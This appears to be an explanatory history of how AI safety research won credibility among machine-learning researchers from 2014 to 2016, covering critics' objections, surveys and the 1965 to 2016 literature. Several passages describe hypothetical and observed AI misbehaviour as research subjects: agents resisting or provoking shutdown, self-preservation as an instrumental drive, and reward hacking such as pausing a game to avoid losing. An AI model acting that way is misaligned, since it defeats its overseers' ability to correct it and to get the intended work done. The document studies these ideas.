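# How AI safety research gained credibility among machine-learning researchers in the mid-2010s

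## AI safety before 2015, and how machine learning decides what counts as research

Technical AI safety is research on methods for making artificial-intelligence systems behave as intended. It is separate from AI policy, which deals with laws and institutions, and from AI ethics. One part of it, alignment, is about getting a system to pursue what its designers or users want. Many of the people who first took up the subject were worried about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably grave and permanent loss.

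Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve from data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. Around 2014, most machine-learning researchers who had heard of AI safety considered it speculation by outsiders. By about 2018, the main machine-learning conferences were accepting safety papers and hosting safety workshops every year. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives the usual short history, which runs from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned their concerns into a technical agenda. The change was never complete. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article from the mid-2020s, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe".

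### Safety writing up to 2014

The argument that started AI safety dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) treats nearly everything written on the subject before 2000 as speculation. It dates more rigorous work to the 2000s, when writers began to borrow from decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty.

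Two small organisations did much of that borrowing. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Its first mission was to build a friendly, self-improving AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the institute published itself, described the design features that would make such an AI benevolent. The institute later turned from hastening advanced AI to dealing with its dangers, though Burden et al. cannot date the change. Bostrom founded the other organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005.

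The basic tool was the expected-utility maximiser. Suppose an agent assigns a number $U(s)$, its utility, to every outcome $s$, and has a probability $P(s \mid a)$ for each outcome given an action $a$. It then picks the action with the highest value of

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s).$$

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment puts a very capable agent of this sort in charge of making paperclips. More paperclips always means more utility, so the agent converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and fends off anyone who tries to stop it. Changing the goal to making one million paperclips and then shutting down safely does not help, because the agent can never be certain that it has counted correctly. Another recount might raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Since the goal includes no penalty for recounting, the agent keeps recounting and now has a reason to turn the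 planet into counting equipment.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, because each of these helps it achieve that goal. Nick Bostrom developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence". He added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. Nate Soares and colleagues considered an agent with an off switch. The agent will resist being switched off if it assigns that less utility than carrying on, and will provoke its overseers into pressing the switch if it assigns it more. If the designers set the two equal, as Burden et al. recount the result, the agent has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

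These arguments concern an idealised agent, and they depend on the assumption that real systems will resemble it. Burden et al. raise this difficulty themselves, noting that humans are generally intelligent but do not obviously maximise any utility function. Other safety writing relied less on decision theory. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* used thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily.

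Little of this appeared in the channels that computer scientists watched. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum seeded with his own blog posts, and it became a main place for discussion. Other work appeared in edited volumes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for a Cambridge handbook. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four chapters in a peer-reviewed Springer book and four papers aimed at journals, two published and two awaiting a decision. There were also small specialist meetings, such as the spring symposium on "Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement" held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2014).

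Staying outside the journals was partly a choice. By April 2011 a LessWrong post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, had argued that articles on websites seemed to have gained more attention than those in journals, that journal articles took time, money and expertise, that reviewers disliked novelty, and that it was easier to collaborate with established academics who had already overcome these obstacles. Several commenters disagreed. One argued that reviewers' criticisms make a paper better, and that readers who don't know the area are right to give reviewed work more weight. Another suggested that FHI write for journals and SIAI not do so.

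SIAI changed course two years later. By April 2013 it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) reported that it had handed its public conference, the Singularity Summit, to another organisation and would focus on "Friendly AI math research". *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014) left most outreach to FHI, to newer centres at Cambridge and MIT, and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. MIRI's output was still mostly in-house. Its *2014 review* (2015) counts 14 technical papers and reports, 15 analyses, 5 strategic papers and 54 interviews with experts. MIRI hired two research fellows in 2014.

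Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments of the preceding decade and drew press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but the community behind it remained tiny. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) estimated that about 100 people worldwide were fully engaged in the work, and that only about a dozen of them had formal training in computer science, mathematics or another relevant field. These rough figures help explain why a machine-learning researcher in 2014 could go years without meeting anyone who worked on the subject.

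### Where the name came from

In the 2000s, people writing about AI safety called the subject "Friendly AI" or "machine ethics". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and "AI Safety" as its short form, in 2010, and to have presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. He and his co-author acknowledge that someone may have used the phrase informally before, and that a 1995 journal article had "Safe AI" in its title.

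Yampolskiy argued in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions were misguided, and proposed "a new science of safety engineering" instead. He told Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, in an interview that machine ethics tries to build an artificial moral judge, while safety engineering treats an AI system as a product and checks whether it meets its specification. His example was a military drone that can locate possible targets on its own but needs a person's decision to fire. Muehlhauser thought the two approaches were complementary, because such constraints would not restrain a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence. Yampolskiy agreed that they would not, and concluded that nobody should build such machines.

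The engineering term "AI safety" could also cover ordinary malfunctions, and its meaning soon broadened. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) follows the term from worries about hypothetical superintelligence, through accidents in machine-learning systems, to a broad usage that some now extend to deliberate misuse. In the 2010s people usually divided the field into near-term safety, which dealt with failures of existing systems, and long-term safety, which dealt with dangers from much more capable future ones. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker tried to connect the two. They listed failures from 1959 to 2016, including a fatal crash of a self-driving car and a Twitter chatbot that turned abusive, and interpreted the list as an exponential trend that would continue as systems became far more capable. The list is weak evidence for such a trend, because it contains only sixteen incidents, many of them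 taken from press reports, and reporters cover AI more closely now than they did in 1983. It did give safety writers real failures to cite, rather than only thought experiments.

### Machine learning after 2012

While this small literature grew, machine learning changed almost completely. Neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain, were decades old, but from 2012 faster hardware let researchers train much larger ones with many layers, a practice known as deep learning. These networks soon succeeded at image recognition, then at Atari video games, then at the board game Go. The computing power used by the leading systems had doubled about every two years before 2012, but afterwards it doubled every few months (Burden et al. give both 3.4 and 5.7 months in the same chapter).

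The Atari and Go results drew on reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A robot vacuum cleaner makes a convenient example. Its designer writes a reward function, the rule that scores the agent's behaviour and so defines its goal: one point for each gram of dirt that enters the bag. At first the robot moves at random. Whenever a move leads to points, the training algorithm makes that move more likely in similar situations, and after many thousands of attempts the robot heads straight for the dusty corners. Formally, the algorithm looks for the way of behaving that gives the highest expected total of rewards,

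$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T \,\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step.

The owner wants a clean floor, but the formula counts only the grams of dirt collected. A robot that could open its own bag would score best by repeatedly emptying it onto the carpet and sucking the dirt up again. Earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking, and it happens in practice. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention a learning program that rode a simulated bicycle in circles around its target, one that paused a game to avoid losing it, and one that kept touching a football because touches counted as possession.

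The vacuum cleaner and the paperclip factory both go wrong because they maximise a quantity that poorly represents what somebody wanted. Decision theorists and machine-learning researchers therefore already shared some mathematics, but they had no shared idea of what a finished piece of research looks like.

### How a machine-learning paper earns acceptance

In most sciences researchers build their reputations through journals, but in machine learning they do so chiefly through three annual conferences: NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, renamed NeurIPS in 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Speed is a large part of the reason. One commenter in the LessWrong exchange of 2011 looked up several journals and found that papers waited an average of nearly two years for publication. Conferences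 have fixed deadlines, and authors get a decision within months. Even that has come to feel slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest conferences take about three months.

A typical paper starts as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before anyone has reviewed it. Posting establishes who had the idea first and lets colleagues read the paper at once. It is not evidence of quality, because the server's moderators check little beyond whether the text looks like a scholarly paper in the right subject.

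The authors may then send an early or short version to a workshop, a one-day or half-day meeting attached to a conference. Volunteers choose a theme, propose it to the conference, invite speakers and find reviewers, often among themselves and their friends. Review is lighter than for the main conference, and workshops may accept unfinished results or position statements. Workshop papers usually do not count as formal publications, so the authors can collect comments, add experiments and submit a fuller version elsewhere. A workshop is the easiest way for a new subject to get into a conference. Many papers on established subjects skip this step.

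The main track consists of the conference's peer-reviewed papers, which count most for a researcher's career. The programme chairs, senior researchers who serve for a year, divide the submissions among area chairs, who each oversee several reviewers per paper. The reviewers are other machine-learning researchers, from doctoral students to professors, who work unpaid alongside their own research. At NIPS and ICML they do not see the authors' names. They write reports and score the papers, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the reply. The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection to the programme chairs, who reject most submissions.

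Machine-learning conferences ask reviewers to judge whether a paper is sound, new, clear and significant. A paper that only argued that a robot vacuum cleaner may pursue the wrong goal would not be accepted as a contribution. It would have to define the problem, for instance with a simulated room, a stated reward function and a separate measure of how clean the floor ends up. It would also need a method, such as letting the owner correct the reward from time to time, and either a theorem showing that the method works under stated assumptions or an experiment in which the floor ends up cleaner. Finally, it would have to compare the method with the best earlier ones in the same room. Reviewers can check all of this without holding any view about superintelligence.

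Safety writers were used to a different kind of judgement. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, sustained through web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights from their study how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation. This works well enough among people who know one another, but outsiders cannot check the reputations. The field also had no large venue of its own comparable to NIPS. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still found no independent conference for AI safety, only workshops and panels at the larger AI meetings.

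Credibility here means colleagues' readiness to treat work as legitimate research, which they show by agreeing to review it, cite it, fund it and hire people to continue it. It differs from correctness, because reviewers accept some mistaken papers and reject some sound ones, and from fame, which Bostrom's book had plenty of by the end of 2014. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) adds that a discipline's boundaries affect who counts as an expert in public debate, and that the effect is stronger once journals, conferences, funders and university departments are organized around them.

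## Why machine-learning researchers doubted that AI safety was a science

The publicity around *Superintelligence* led several well-known AI researchers to explain in public why they would not work on AI safety. Most of them were answering Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose warnings were widely reported in newspapers, and few engaged with the technical literature. They often made several complaints in one interview, although the complaints need different answers. A more precise definition of superintelligence, for example, might answer the complaint that the subject is too vague, but not the complaint that superintelligence is centuries away.

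### Too remote to study

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known statement of this doubt. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may one day settle and overcrowd the planet, but nobody can do anything useful about that now. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 and said he had no objection to committees on the question but did not want to be on one.

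Ng accepted that an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to "productively work on that" today. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", so a researcher studying its safety in 2015 would probably be studying the wrong kind of system. As evidence, he cited translation programs, which had processed nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. In a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people label the training examples by hand, and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough beyond it would come.

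Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company iRobot made the Roomba, reached a similar view from his own field. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he pointed out that people had built winged aircraft for over a century before researchers at MIT got one to land on a branch like a bird. Faster computers helped, but the researchers first had to work out the mathematics of stalling flight. Brooks thought that a machine able to outwit people would require many harder advances than this, and most likely centuries of work. He also cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's and tended to put the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, which would also apply to his own estimate of centuries.

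Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, answered Ng in a podcast, *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Conn, 2016). She said that overpopulation is already a problem on Earth, and suggested solving it now so that it doesn't become a problem on Mars. Her answer takes Ng's metaphor more literally than he meant it, but its serious point is that work on present systems might also help with later ones.

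Others replied that the argument for concern had never depended on a breakthrough coming soon. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted Bostrom's statement that he was not claiming one was near. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

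The Rutherford story shows that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about timing, but it doesn't answer Ng's stronger point. A physicist who took up reactor safety in 1932 would have had no reactor design to examine. To answer Ng, someone had to find work that was feasible with the systems of 2016 and likely to apply to later ones. His evidence from translation is weaker now, since language models trained mostly on unlabelled text translate well. But it is still unclear how much a safety researcher in 2015 could have done to prepare for those models.

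### Too vague to work on

MIT Technology Review reported in June 2016 that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had criticised discussions of AI's dangers as too vague for scientists or engineers to engage with productively. A machine-learning researcher could accept every argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and still not know what experiment to run, what to measure, or what would count as progress.

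In his lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) illustrated the difficulty with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human being come to harm. He asked how anyone would explain "harm" to a computer that understands only a programming language. He imagined telling his laptop to reduce the load on its hard drive. The laptop reports success after deleting a dataset that took him years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and all its copies.

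Safety writers had been describing failures like this for years, so Etzioni was not denying that the problem existed. In a LessWrong thread started by SeekingEternity (2014), a commenter noted that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety challenges, although it did not deal with superintelligence. He objected to the form of the later discussion.

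Some researchers who took safety seriously agreed with him. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post that introduced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Olah (2016) conceded that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Etzioni welcomed *Concrete Problems* because its scenarios were specific enough for real research.

### Written by people who do not build AI

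Brooks complained of prominent people "who are in tech but not AI". Ng began his reply to Musk and Hawking, "For those of us shipping AI technology". Even Dario Amodei, the Google researcher who led *Concrete Problems* with Chris Olah, said on Conn's podcast that Bostrom and Yudkowsky "come from outside the ML field", though he found their work thought-provoking.

Machine-learning researchers had a fair argument for their doubts, even if those doubts can look like professional snobbery. The case for danger depended on whether real systems would come to resemble an idealised maximiser. People who trained neural networks every day had direct experience of how such systems behave and fail, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly lacked. But experience with the systems of 2015 is a poor guide to systems that work differently, as Ng himself expected the dangerous ones to do.

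One reply to the claim that only outsiders worried about AI risk was to name insiders who did. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed some, among them David McAllester, a Fellow of AAAI with over a hundred publications, who believed that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves. Dafoe and Russell added Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, and Russell was an insider himself. These examples refute the claim, but they can't show how common the worry was, because anyone compiling such a list looks for people who agree. Finding that out required surveying a sample of researchers.

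### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In March 2016, at Etzioni's request, AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, people honoured for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that far outdoes even the most brilliant people at almost everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with others. Its only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

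| Answer | Share | Fellows (out of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, in an article whose subtitle claimed that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat. By their account, he called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that anyone who chose a later date was unworried. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom thought that existing surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Etzioni's inference would therefore have classed both men as unworried, although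 both were concerned about the risk. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the same figures could have been reported under the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell countered that survey with one by Bostrom, who had polled the hundred most-cited AI researchers and did ask about consequences. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". According to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary of the exchange, Dafoe and Russell also wrote a longer analysis in which they compared the dates forecast in the two surveys and found them similar.

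In his response, dated 2 November, Etzioni did not address the missing question. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, welcomed the agreement that claims about risk should rest on data, and said that differences remained over the details.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll measured. It is reasonable evidence that few senior AI researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence within 25 years, although the 113 Fellows who did not reply may have thought differently. It did not measure their views on danger, and it does not support Ng's estimate of hundreds of years, because the third answer covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Etzioni himself blurred the result further that autumn in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, where he described the question as being about a system "as smart as people are in the broad sense", a much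 lower bar than the definition the Fellows had read.

Bostrom's survey doesn't show that most experts were alarmed, either. A researcher who gives a 15% chance of a bad outcome may well expect a good one, and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction. Together, the two surveys suggest that many researchers thought the event distant and possibly harmful. Etzioni came close to this position. He told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more, but on GeekWire's radio show he called existential risk "way overblown" and less likely than an annihilating asteroid strike. The dispute was partly about how much a danger on that timescale should matter to working scientists now. Larger surveys later measured researchers' views on this more directly.

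### Human drives in machines

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, thought people feared AI because they wrongly assumed that any intelligent thing would want to survive and dominate, as people do. In an email interview published by Business Insider as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he wrote that there was no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy. He thought they would acquire destructive drives only if engineers built them in, and he couldn't see why engineers would do that.

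Brooks used one of his own robots as an example. A Roomba circles over a dirty patch until the banging of grit in its suction system dies down, but it does not know that humans exist or that its job is to clean their houses. He argued that an AI would need both intent and an understanding of people before it could be malevolent, and that deep learning would not give it intent. Etzioni distinguished intelligence from autonomy. In a passage quoted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared the idea of an AI acting for its own purposes to a calculator making its own calculations. He later gave the example of AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go but could not decide to play a different game.

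In February 2016 LeCun returned to the subject on Facebook, writing that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He marked the post as not really serious and ended it by proposing a specialised AI whose only purpose would be to destroy any malevolent general one. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) objected that the worry was about machines that do harm incidentally while pursuing some other goal, and that nobody he knew of was worried about malevolence. He quoted Russell's short mathematical version of the worry.

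Suppose the outcome depends on $n$ variables, but the objective mentions only $k$ of them, with $k < n$. A system that optimises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The robot vacuum cleaner makes a small example with $n = 2$ and $k = 1$. Let it divide ten units of battery power between suction, $s$, and careful steering, $c$, and let its reward count only suction:

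$$\max_{s,\,c \,\ge\, 0} \; s \quad \text{subject to} \quad s + c = 10.$$

The solution is $s = 10$ and $c = 0$, so the robot cleans as hard as it can and makes no effort to avoid the furniture. If the owner's real preference were the product $s \times c$, the best choice would be five units of each, and the robot's choice would score zero. The robot can fail this way without any hostility or wish to survive.

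The same reasoning leads to self-preservation, as Omohundro had argued, because a robot can't collect dirt after someone switches it off. According to a press article reproduced on the website Parlons Futur, Russell objected to LeCun's repeated claim that machines would have no self-preservation instinct. LeCun responded that the argument applied only in a "fantasy world" where engineers were smart enough to build super-intelligent machines but so "ridiculously stupid" that they gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

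By this stage Russell and LeCun had moved from arguing about human drives to arguing about whether competent engineers would reliably notice a bad objective before it did damage. The reward hacking already seen in simple simulations favours Russell, since capable researchers wrote those objectives and were surprised by the results. LeCun could fairly answer that the researchers found and fixed the mistakes, and that engineers would test a powerful system more carefully than a toy. But his remark about brakes assumes that an off switch is easy to add. Etzioni wanted an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system, but Soares and colleagues had shown how hard it is to design a maximiser that leaves its switch alone.

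In 2016, nobody could settle the empirical question of whether trained neural networks would behave like maximisers. LeCun has not changed his mind, and in October 2023 he called fears of human extinction from AI "preposterous" and blamed science fiction for them, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023).

### Harm to the field, and the White House workshops

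The remaining complaint was that talking about the danger at all did harm. Ng wrote on Quora that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". In March 2017, Stanford GSB (2017) reported him saying that the hype was being used to whitewash a more serious issue, the loss of jobs to automation. GeekWire reported that Etzioni told a Seattle audience that the image of evil AI distracted people from the issues of jobs and autonomous weapons. A related dispute later divided AI safety from AI ethics.

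Ng didn't identify any misspent money, and so few people worked on AI safety in 2016 that the sums can't have been large. Attention is harder to measure than money. Dafoe and Russell answered a related charge, that pessimists ignore the benefits of AI, by pointing out that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. This is a good answer to that charge, but it doesn't show that the public and politicians can worry about two things at once.

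Many researchers also feared losing their funding. AI had been through "winters", periods when disappointment led to funding cuts, and a public scare might cause another. This fear was evident at four meetings on AI that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held in 2016. Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the third, on safety, in Pittsburgh on 27 and 28 June. One attendee, who cared about the long-term problem of controlling advanced AI, described it in *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*.

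Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, who claimed to speak for the consensus of the university's computer scientists, told the audience that AI could soon save many lives, but that a single accident might frighten the public into freezing research. He was talking about the next 12 to 24 months. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which Europe had largely failed to adopt after a public backlash. Both men saw safety research partly as a way to prevent bad publicity, and speculation about superintelligence seemed to them likely to create more of it.

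The long-term problem got a cool reception. The audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft brought up superintelligence and said that scientists should address the concerns. People listened politely when Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke about the difficulty of specifying values, but nobody asked him about it in the panel that followed. Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon wanted to deal with existing problems "before we talk about Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Amodei described long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk", said it was too early to work on them directly, and recommended starting with current systems.

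Yet much of the technical programme would have been familiar to a safety writer. Several speakers discussed how hard it is to choose a good objective, and Horvitz covered reinforcement learners that short-circuit their own reward. Conn, who watched all four meetings that summer, also noticed that speakers insisted only short-term issues deserved discussion, then described research on control, transparency and bias, which she thought mattered for advanced systems too.

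The attendee estimated an audience of 70 to 100 at any one time, spoke to about a dozen people from outside the existential-risk organisations, and warned that the notes omit most of the routine material. Both observers wanted long-term safety taken more seriously, so their impressions of the mood should be read with some caution. Their reports of a good deal of interest in safety as an engineering matter are more believable because both disagreed with most of the room.

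David Krueger describes a similar experience as a student, though in a memoir he wrote in 2026, after a decade of campaigning on the issue. When he began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, he expected that the experts would have good reasons for not worrying about extinction, be eager for AI to replace humanity, or not have really thought about it. He found that most had not really thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy, though he admits that he doesn't remember the conversation well.

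Krueger has firmer evidence for what happened after Bostrom's book came out. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio and posted the interview to the group's mailing list. Krueger, then a master's student, objected, and the thread ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger recalls Bengio blaming the concern on too much science fiction, and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Krueger also writes that virtually everyone he talked to in those years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. Memory tends to exaggerate such generalisations, and Bengio was at least willing to argue with him. Bengio later became a prominent advocate for work on these risks.

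Krueger thinks that researchers engaged with AI safety only because press coverage forced them to defend themselves, while the Pittsburgh attendee suspected that sensational articles had made them less willing to take it seriously. Both may be right, since researchers who feel attacked have a reason to respond even if they are less willing to consider the arguments.

### Which doubts research could answer

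Published technical work could answer the complaint about vagueness most directly. A paper that met the conferences' ordinary standards would give Etzioni the specific problem he asked for. If people who built AI systems wrote such papers, they could also weaken the complaint about outsiders. The Pittsburgh attendee thought that *Concrete Problems* was essentially similar to much of MIRI's work, in somewhat different language, and that mainstream researchers had received it far better. If that is correct, the authors' standing and vocabulary had a large effect on how the paper was received.

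Experiments could answer part of the objection about human drives by showing that a trained agent can do damage with no malice or survival instinct in its code. But this would not establish that a far more capable system would resist its operators, or that LeCun's careful engineers would fail to catch the fault in time.

No experiment on a 2016 system could show when superintelligence would arrive. Researchers could avoid Ng's objection by choosing problems that were worth solving for existing products, as Amodei recommended, but a sceptic could value the results and still think the distant danger was not worth anyone's time. The complaint about distraction was even harder to answer with a paper, because whether a scientist should spend the next year on reward hacking or on the effect of automation on jobs depends on what that scientist thinks matters most.

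## Endorsement by established scientists, and the first research money

Publishing research to answer Etzioni's complaint was professionally risky. In 2014, a doctoral student who wanted to study AI safety could point to very few senior colleagues who approved of the subject, and no funder ran a grant programme for it. Both changed during 2015, largely because of the Future of Life Institute, a small charity.

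### The Puerto Rico meeting

The institute's founders included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Less than a year after starting it, they invited AI researchers to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of mostly people who worked in AI. They included the three founders of DeepMind, the London company Google had bought a year earlier, as well as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, Stuart Russell, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part and Tallinn paid for the meeting himself.

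The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* show two very different groups. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, had helped found machine learning, and Tom Mitchell had been the first chair of Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department. Bostrom came from Oxford, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Muehlhauser came from MIRI. The participants also included several doctoral students, among them Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Viktoriya Krakovna, who later worked in AI safety. The biographies do not include LeCun, Etzioni, Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning.

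Only one of the four themed sessions dealt with existential risk. Speakers discussed jobs and the economy on Saturday afternoon and the law on Monday morning. On Sunday morning Mitchell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke about how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the organisers asked everyone to leave questions about machines' goals until later in the day. The session on existential risk, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", followed that afternoon. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave the talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Each lunch break left more than two hours for conversation on the beach.

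The organisers admitted no reporters, promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, and kept the meeting secret until it was over. Newspapers at the time illustrated stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator, and these precautions let professors admit to some worry, or dismiss the subject, without being quoted in the press. They also mean that nobody outside the room can check whether the discussions changed any minds.

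### The open letter

On 11 January, Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the meeting's main product, a letter of a few paragraphs from the Future of Life Institute titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signers said that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should learn how to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and explained this as a requirement hardly any engineer would dispute, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

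The letter does not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential", and it gives no dates or probabilities, so people worried about self-driving cars and people worried about the end of the world could both sign it. Bloomberg reported at the time that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was unfair to AI research.

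The details were in a twelve-page document attached to the letter, which has the same main title. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote it. They divided the technical work into four problems, which the robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate:

- Verification means checking that the builders built the system right, for example that the program really does give one point per gram of dirt.
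- Validity means checking that they built the right system. A reward for dirt collected fails here, because the owner wants a clean floor.
- Security means stopping an intruder from tampering with the robot.
- Control means being able to correct the robot after getting one of the other things wrong, for instance by switching it off.

Verification and security were established parts of computer science, while control was a subject MIRI had been writing about for years. Listing them together made control look like a related problem. The document also covered driverless cars and autonomous weapons, and it quoted Horvitz only near the end, on the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems. Some people still took it as an attack on the field. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote in a later published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016),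 that critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

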